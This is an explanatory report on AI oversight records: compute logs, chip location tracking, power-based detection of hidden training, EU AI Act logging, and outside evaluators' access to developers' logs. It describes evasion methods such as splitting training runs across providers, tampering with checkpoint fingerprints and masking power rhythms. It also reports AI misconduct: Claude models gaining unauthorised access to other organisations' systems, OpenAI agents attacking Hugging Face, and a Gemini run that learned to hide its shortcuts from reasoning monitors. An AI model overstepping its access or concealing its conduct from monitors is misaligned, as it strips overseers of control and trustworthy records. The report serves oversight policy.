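A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among cloud providers. It could rent 32,000 chips from one provider for 18 days, save the partly trained model in a file called a checkpoint, and continue from that file at the next provider. The model would be finished after five providers and 90 days. Each provider would have logged 2 × 10^25 operations and correctly found that its job was below 10^26.

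Splitting the run changes what each provider can see but not the developer's duties, because the laws count all the training behind a model. Each of the five jobs would still be twice the EU's threshold of 10^25, so splitting the run would not help against a provider that used that threshold. The developer would need more than ten providers to keep every job below it.

The customer's name would connect the five jobs if the developer used the same one each time, but the developer could rent through subsidiaries. The checkpoint is a better link, because each provider after the first starts from the model file the previous one saved. If each provider sent a central register a fingerprint of that file at the start and end of its job, along with the chip-hours used, the register could be used to link the five jobs and calculate that they total 10^26 operations.

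A developer could change one number in the file when moving it between providers, which would alter an ordinary fingerprint without harming the model. To catch this, the register would need a comparison that tolerates small changes, or inspectors would need access to the files. Shavit's transcript would also help, because a transcript that begins with a half-trained model does not show where that model came from.

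Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that an auditor has to check both that the computing power it can see went where the company says and that the company has no more elsewhere. All five providers could pass the first check while the developer fails the second. Similarly, in the crash investigation at Triton, each of two driver accounts looked legal until investigators combined their hours.

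A register could make it harder to split up a training run by collecting reports on much smaller jobs than the law is meant to regulate. If providers reported every job above 10^24 operations, or about 960 chips for 30 days, a developer would need more than 100 jobs to avoid being reported. But the register would also include many ordinary customers.

### Chips that report their location

Congress may soon require some tracking of chips, though not of how owners use them. The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, would require exported chips to carry a security mechanism that helps verify their location. The Commerce Department would choose among options including inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

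A location signal can rely on the speed of light. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer by speeding the answer up. Response time is therefore a good independent signal if the answer really comes from that chip. A company attestation is much weaker, since relying on it repeats the trucking rule's mistake of letting an interested party vouch for itself.

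The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators were considering it in November for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the bill at length and makes two useful criticisms. The inspections would only have to be "periodic", so a company might know when to move chips out of sight. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every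 exported advanced chip's location and user, which is the inventory that Shavit's random checks would need.

The bill would give Commerce a year after enactment to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. The bill covers only chips abroad, so it would not give regulators information about training runs in the United States.

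### Power, network traffic and chip counters

Chips have to draw current to compute, much as a truck has to run its engine to move, and somebody outside the company can measure that current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensing coil outside the chip. He trained a monitor on permitted work, which consisted of idling and inference (using a finished model to answer requests). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

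The monitor depends on an accurate sample of permitted work. When Kimpson's sample omitted idling, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if an operator secretly trained a model while the sample was being recorded, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. An inspector would need to choose the permitted tasks and supervise the recording, which is a closer check than American regulators gave most logging devices.

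A meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a coil on every chip. During training, thousands of chips typically calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. When an operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second.

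The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. It greatly varied the amount of work in each training step, which hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. The method also required 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well, which would raise the example run from 2.9 million chip-days to between 5.6 million and 10.6 million.

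These results are encouraging, but the building-level tests used simulated power data, and the researchers measured the extra cost only in small training runs. Both detectors also look for differences between training and inference. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because the model generates many attempts at each task before its weights are updated, and generating an attempt is inference. A detector that treats all inference as permitted could miss some of the computation that counts towards California's threshold.

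A power reading also does not give an exact count of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats it as an open question how tightly power readings can bound hidden computation, and derives a cautious upper limit from the hardware's physical properties. An upper limit may be enough in practice, because if a data centre declares no large training run, a regulator only needs to know whether its unexplained power could have supported one.

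Network traffic could also help distinguish training a large model from running one, because training needs far faster connections between chips. An outsider could measure the volume of traffic without reading it. However, the operator owns the cables and switches inside a data centre, so a regulator would have to attach its own equipment. Operators could also make their chips exchange results less often to hide training, although this might slow the training or weaken the model.

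Counters built into the chips can show how busy they are with almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses such readings to classify workloads and presents this as a less intrusive option for regulators. However, the operator controls the chip that produces the readings, much as a carrier controlled the vendor it paid. Counters would be useful for finding accidental errors and for comparing with a power meter, but they should not be the only evidence against a company that wants to cheat.

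In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of checks so that no single one has to be perfect. The layers are features inside the chips, two kinds of external device, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Secured chips could rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result, while power meters could check that the declared work accounts for the data centre's total power use. Finding secret data centres is a separate task, because the regulator can't meter a site it doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats it separately.

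Little of this is ready for routine use. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that an international pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A domestic rule could start with simpler methods, because a regulator can subpoena a cloud company's billing records.

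### Logging every job

The newest proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026), suggests that AI companies log all their computing work, not just training runs, so that they can prove they have slowed their research. Each entry would give the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Entries for research work would also point to the code, the data, and the person or AI agent that started the job.

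The company would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the proposal's example, a company spends 66% of its computing power on making its models more capable and agrees to cut this to 20%. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so that readers could judge whether the company had labelled them fairly.

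The labels are the hardest part, as the personal-use label is in trucking. A meter records chip-hours, but the company decides whether an experiment counts as safety research or capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit they can't give a precise definition. They would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, which would at least remove the easiest excuse for mislabeling a job.

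They also say their basic method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, and estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the company's size. If the 6% applies to a company's total computing power, one with 540,000 chips could misreport 32,400 of them, enough to complete the entire example run in 90 days.

### Does computing power still show how capable a model is?

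Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more operations is generally more capable, much as trucking's hour limits are based on the assumption that a driver gets more tired with each hour. But the link between operations and capability changes much faster than the link between hours and fatigue, which is roughly the same now as it was in 1938.

The clearest recent evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and is closely related to perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

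Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the trend in pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, which would suggest a slowdown. If better methods caused the acceleration, models below a fixed computing-power threshold may now be as capable as earlier models well above it.

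gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation, without claiming that it is definitely right. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and a larger supply of computing power at nearly the same time. Part of the sudden improvement would then be delayed ordinary progress, and part would come from more operations. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations each model took, so a reliable compute log would settle much of the disagreement.

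The data are also limited to 13 models from one company, which tested them on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape partly results from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public data and designs from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, nearly doubling every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations with 2019 methods would then need about 2.3 × 10^24 with 2025 methods, which is below even the EU threshold.

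This calculation is only a rough guide because it extrapolates from very small models to one ten million times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could shift estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also notes that many efficiency gains may come from techniques that work better at larger scale. If so, developers with the most computing power benefit most from new methods, and a compute log would still show which companies are most likely to build the strongest models.

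According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly found little difference in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Pretraining loss was therefore a poor guide to capability for most of that period.

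Pachocki nevertheless wants companies to use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the effort but identified three drawbacks that a full system of limits would have to address. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, but a compute log can at least count the chip-hours spent on it.

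Loss is also easier to manipulate than chip-hours. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, although it might be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but could miss a subtler one. Training a model badly on purpose uses just as many chip-hours as training it well.

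A regulator should therefore use a compute threshold to decide whom to examine and use tests of the model to judge how dangerous it is. The threshold also has to be easy to change. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new law from Parliament. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

### Putting the six questions to compute logs

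The proposals have no common legal basis. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires, then moving to financial filings or a new regulation, where companies would face more serious penalties for false figures. This could work quickly for a few willing companies. The fate of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposals shows the danger of relying on an executive order, and inspections without a statute would also be open to the constitutional challenge that truckers brought.

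Shavit would require logging on specialised data-centre chips but not on personal computers, because he considers monitoring everyone's machines ethically unacceptable. As with the exemption for short-haul drivers, lawmakers would be accepting some unmonitored harm because wider coverage would be too burdensome. The exemption for personal computers will become harder to defend if better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips.

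Several proposals would use a recorder that the developer does not make, which is an advantage over the typical AI log. Someone still has to test the recorder in an actual data centre. A surprise run of a known job would test a power meter as well as it would test logging software.

The trucking lesson about penalties matters most for falsification. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the assumed $174 million rent for the example run. A power meter might make falsification likely to be caught, but the fine would hardly affect the budget. Public embarrassment or losing access to rented chips would probably deter falsification more.

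Shavit's design protects privacy best because developers would keep their data and models, and inspectors would work mainly with fingerprints of them. Dean and Larsen's log would reveal far more, including transcripts of what customers asked the model, unless a customer had a special arrangement against storing data. An auditor could need some transcripts to check that a company had really been serving customers, but including them would turn a log of chip-hours into a store of private conversations, like the one a court ordered OpenAI to keep. A safer version would leave the transcripts out of the log and let the auditor see a small random sample.

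The last question, whether the rule reduces the harm or only the logged behaviour, has the least satisfactory answer. Limits on one kind of training may push companies towards another, just as drivers who could no longer hide hours drove faster. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could store up better training methods and use them all when the limit ended. They still think a limit would be worthwhile, because the delay itself would gain time. A regulator could watch for both effects by logging reinforcement learning separately and by testing new models for dangerous abilities whether or not they cross the threshold.

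## Logging what an AI system does: the European rule and developers' own records

A compute log can show that a company trained a large model, but not that the model later rejected a job applicant unfairly or broke into somebody's computers. Investigating such events requires a system log. The European Union's AI Act will require these logs for high-risk systems from December 2027. The companies that build the most advanced models already keep far larger logs voluntarily, and in autumn 2026 two of these companies agreed to let outsiders read some of their logs.

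### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires automatic recording but leaves most of the detail open. The log must help people notice when the system may cause harm or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider, the company that develops or sells the system, monitor it after the sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor it day to day. For a hiring tool, the provider is usually a software firm and the deployer is the employer.

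Article 12 names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station camera with a police watch list. According to a summary of *Article 12*, these systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, the provider decides which events are relevant. The trucking rule left device makers far less choice, since its technical standard set even the speed at which a truck counts as moving.

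Articles 19 and 26(6) of the European rule require both providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as truck carriers do. Some companies may overlook the providers' duty. *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance notes, lists the six-month minimum only for deployers.

Under the AI Act, each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If a hiring tool runs on the software firm's servers, the employer may have nothing to keep. It could lawfully tell an inspector that it had no logs, and the inspector would have to approach the software firm, which may be in another country. By contrast, the trucking rule makes the carrier responsible even when a vendor holds the records, as Extra Mile's vendor did.

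### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before the duties for hiring tools were due to start. The EU had separated it from a wider package of digital laws so that it would take effect in time, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

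The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives both dates and notes that the amendment clarified a grace period for existing systems.

Under that grace period, in Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore leave it without logs for years. If the firm replaced the language model inside the tool every few months, a regulator would have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. FMCSA faced a similar question with glider kits.

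The delay also gives standards bodies time to work out what a good log contains. The draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. By June it had reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, stressed that neither was finished.

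According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log, and organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. The German standards and engineering association VDE describes the European draft as covering how a provider should choose which events to record, what the provider needs for monitoring after the sale, and which events the deployer needs to see. If the Commission formally adopts the European standard, a provider that follows it can presume compliance with Article 12. Providers will still be free to use another method, whereas every ELD has to meet the trucking standard.

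### The log entry for one job applicant

Suppose an employer uses a tool built on a language model to score applicants for a warehouse job, and a recruiter looks at each score before rejecting anyone. The Act does not prescribe an entry for this, but a useful one might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | Outside record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Applicant's receipt for the application, roughly |
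| Input | Application 20417, with a copy of the CV | Applicant's own copy |
| Criteria | Version 3: forklift licence, night shifts | Job advertisement |
| Software | Version of the tool, the model and its settings | Model supplier's bills, in part |
| Origin | Identifiers of the training run and its data | None outside the companies that built it |
| Output | 41 out of 100, "no forklift licence found" | None |
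| Fault | Page 2 of the CV unreadable | Applicant's own copy |
| Human review | Recruiter's login; opened 10:58:10, rejected 10:58:14 | Sign-in records; an interview with the recruiter |

From this entry, an investigator could see that the tool probably missed a licence listed on the unreadable page. *Record-Keeping*, a practical guide to Article 12, recommends the identifiers in the "origin" row so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data behind it.

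Without an outside record of the score, the closest check is to run the same CV through the same version of the tool again. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, so one repeat proves little, but 20 repeats that all score the CV at about 80 would cast serious doubt on a logged score of 41. This test works only if the provider still has the old version, so a rule that requires the log should also require the provider to keep the software for as long as the log.

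Current logs are most likely to lack the last row. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, logging usually covers system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, versions and errors, which is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. But many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or human oversight that nobody really exercises. A four-second review suggests that the recruiter simply accepted the score, though they may have read the CV earlier. Recording review times would also let the employer rank its recruiters by speed, which could push them to read less.

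### Providers assess their own systems

Before selling a hiring tool in the EU, the provider must establish that the tool meets the Act, including the logging duty. Article 43 lets the provider do this itself, as it does for nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they follow the official standards, and AI inside products such as medical devices goes through whatever outside checks the product already needs.

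Most providers will therefore be in much the same position as American ELD makers, who certified their own devices, and will have similar incentives. Employers pay for hiring tools, for example, and a tool's log could help a rejected applicant prove that an employer discriminated. A provider that made its log easy to read or hard to edit might not sell more copies.

According to the Act's preamble, the law should limit outside assessment, at least in the first phase, because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI poses a different kind of risk. This argument is reasonable for now. Canada's testers could check logging devices against a detailed technical standard, while somebody testing a hiring tool's log today would have little more than Article 12 itself. The argument will be much weaker once the logging standards are final.

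Authorities could meanwhile test some systems after they go on sale. A regulator that sent an employer matched job applications to look for discrimination could also use its power under the Act to request the provider's log and check that it recorded each application correctly.

### What developers record about their own models

The Act's logging articles do not cover a developer's tests of an unreleased model, yet records of such tests exposed serious AI incidents in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the cases by searching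 about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did.

In August, while assembling records to share with the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

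Anthropic had kept the evidence of the fourth incident but missed it because its first search covered only the transcripts in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, and staff had not identified all such transcripts. Records of all outgoing network traffic would have been a better starting point, because they would not depend on what staff believed about which tests were isolated.

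The January transcript was more than six months old when Anthropic found it. A company that kept its test records for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would already have deleted this evidence.

Claude may be an unreliable reviewer of its own transcripts, but people could not have reviewed them all without it. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 74 years at 40 hours a week. The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is a good sign. But those incidents all came from tests built by one outside partner, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find a different kind of misconduct.

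Developers also monitor staff use of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that examines records after an action from controls that block the action before it happens. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

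The METR reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, not the underlying logs. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The company may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it. But readers of the public version could not have known that the missing examples suggested weaker monitoring.

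### Outsiders with access to the records

Anthropic has since given METR much closer access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

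According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

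Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower and covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors also published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

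| Assessor at OpenAI | Main records available | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Test and training transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
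| Transluce, six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information |
| Goodfire | Internal workings of models | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The rule on conversations with staff may matter as much as the redactions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Under similar terms, the Williamsburg crash investigators could not have published what former Triton drivers told them unless Triton confirmed it or other evidence proved it.

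In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors had narrow access and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. Transluce itself said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

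The right to describe redactions has already been useful. In November METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report with much greater access, and thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers still cannot check METR's judgment, but they know that it relies largely on evidence they cannot see.

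### Google's accidental penalty

Many of today's models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Developers also often penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that in one run Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, which interfered with this record.

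The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what the model did. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

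The figures come from one accidental run at one company, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The effect occurs because training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it.

This differs from displacement in trucking, where drivers who could no longer hide their hours drove faster but the engine data stayed accurate. An inspector can punish a driver for a 12th hour of driving recorded by the engine without making the record less accurate, because the engine keeps recording whatever the penalty. Punishing drivers for hours they enter by hand gives them a reason to enter false ones. An AI model's written reasoning is much more like these manual entries than like engine data.

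People have motives besides avoiding penalties, such as honesty or fear of getting caught in a lie, so they may hide less than a model in training does. But it is easy to make the same design mistake with them. If the employer in the hiring example disciplined recruiters for every logged override of the tool's score, recruiters would probably stop overriding it or override it without logging it.

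A safer rule would base penalties on evidence that the logged party doesn't write, such as a bank's record of a payment or the result of a repeated test, and would punish a concealed violation more heavily than one disclosed in the log. Some admitted misconduct would then be punished lightly, but a developer that reads in a model's reasoning that it took a shortcut can still investigate, fix the test that allowed it or keep the model out of use.

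### Putting the six questions to system records

The European log has a clear basis in statute, and authorities can request it from the provider without searching the company's premises. METR and OpenAI's assessors get their access through agreements with the companies they examine. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, as Gyges (2026) pointed out in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and it shares a building with some of them.

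Supporters of the arrangement can answer that no law would have produced it this year, and that Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Severe risks can also come from a company's own use of a model long before its public release. The European duty on high-risk systems would not cover any of this period, when developers' own records are most useful.

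Developers' records are hard to test because nobody agrees what a good monitor must catch. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "auditing" before companies make standardised claims that somebody could verify or falsify, and wants the evidence to be public so that standards do not rest on the assessors' private judgment. But METR found concrete flaws in OpenAI's monitoring without a settled science, much as a safety consultant could find ELDs that failed to report odometer readings. Testers can look for such faults now while researchers argue about whether a model would deliberately hide its conduct, which is a harder question.

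A company that deletes awkward log entries risks a fine under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small ones, so a software firm with €10 million in revenue risks at most €300,000. Suppose an honest log would cost that firm a €1 million contract, and a discovered deletion would cost it both the contract and the maximum fine. Deleting the entries would save the firm money on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded 77% (€1 million ÷ €1.3 million). Assessors who work inside a developer have an advantage because they can see records soon after the system creates them, before anybody has a reason to change them.

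The two kinds of record raise different concerns about who holds them. An employer may use logging as a reason to keep applicants' CVs longer, though it could limit the intrusion by storing each CV separately under its normal deletion rules and keeping only a digital fingerprint of it in the log. Developers' records can include customers' conversations, so Anthropic has good reason to protect customer data in its redaction terms. Anthropic can also redact details of model architecture, which protects the company as well as the public. METR is free to dispute a redaction, but this limits abuse only if readers and regulators act on the complaint.

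The delay gives Europe until December 2027 to measure discrimination before the logging duty starts, so that it can later tell whether the harm falls. Counting reports from the organisations that models break into would help check the developer's own figure, because those organisations have their own records and no reason to make the developer look good. However, the count would miss any intrusion that the victim never noticed.

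## Logging what AI agents do across other people's systems

An inspector usually has more outside records for checking an AI agent's log than for checking a hiring tool's, because the agent sends requests to mail servers, shops and banks that keep their own records.

### From identifiers to draft standards

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 11 co-authors, assesses three measures. An agent identifier is a label that shows the recipient of a request that an agent sent it, and perhaps which agent. Real-time monitoring uses software that checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them. An activity log stores some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

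An agent's identifier connects records at different organisations. Suppose a regulator hears of several payments in the same scam. If the payments carry an agent's identifier, the regulator can look up the agent's "agent card", which might name its user and its deployer (the company that runs it for users). The regulator can then ask the deployer to investigate. Without the identifier, the regulator may not know whose log to ask for.

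*Visibility into AI Agents* describes logs kept by both the deployer and the services an agent uses. The deployer can see how the agent arrived at an action, while the service can see its effect. The paper supports more detailed records for riskier activities, but it does not call for immediate adoption, on the grounds that the measures and their drawbacks need more research.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also proposed ways to tie an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. They compare this to licence plates, which a registry links to drivers. Passers-by can't tell a driver's name from a plate, and they would likewise let only authorised parties see who is behind an agent. A plate leads to the car's owner, who may not have been driving, and an agent's identifier could similarly lead to someone whose account another person was using.

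The 2025 paper also proposes shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. A company can benefit from an undo function even if nobody else has one, but identifiers help only if the services receiving them can recognise them.

Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST, the US standards agency. The project would examine how to trace an action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It would adapt existing login standards instead of creating new ones. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November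 talk on NIST's next steps.

A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would require tamper-evident records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that recorded a payment without the payee or the amount would be of little use to an investigator.

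Neither draft requires anyone to keep a log. The EU's logging requirement will be binding, but it will apply to an agent only if its use or product counts as high-risk, which probably excludes an agent that books travel.

### What agents on the market record

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025:

| Documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
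|---|---|
| Detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of reasoning, without a detailed trace | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Published labels and internet addresses that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Web traffic that imitates a person's browser | 6 |
| Cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |

These figures are nearly a year old and rely on public information and developers' comments. The researchers did not test the products, and only four developers gave substantive comments, so some agents may keep undocumented records. A trace that a user can watch may not be stored anywhere an investigator could find it.

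OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm where the request came from, but it would need OpenAI's records to identify the user.

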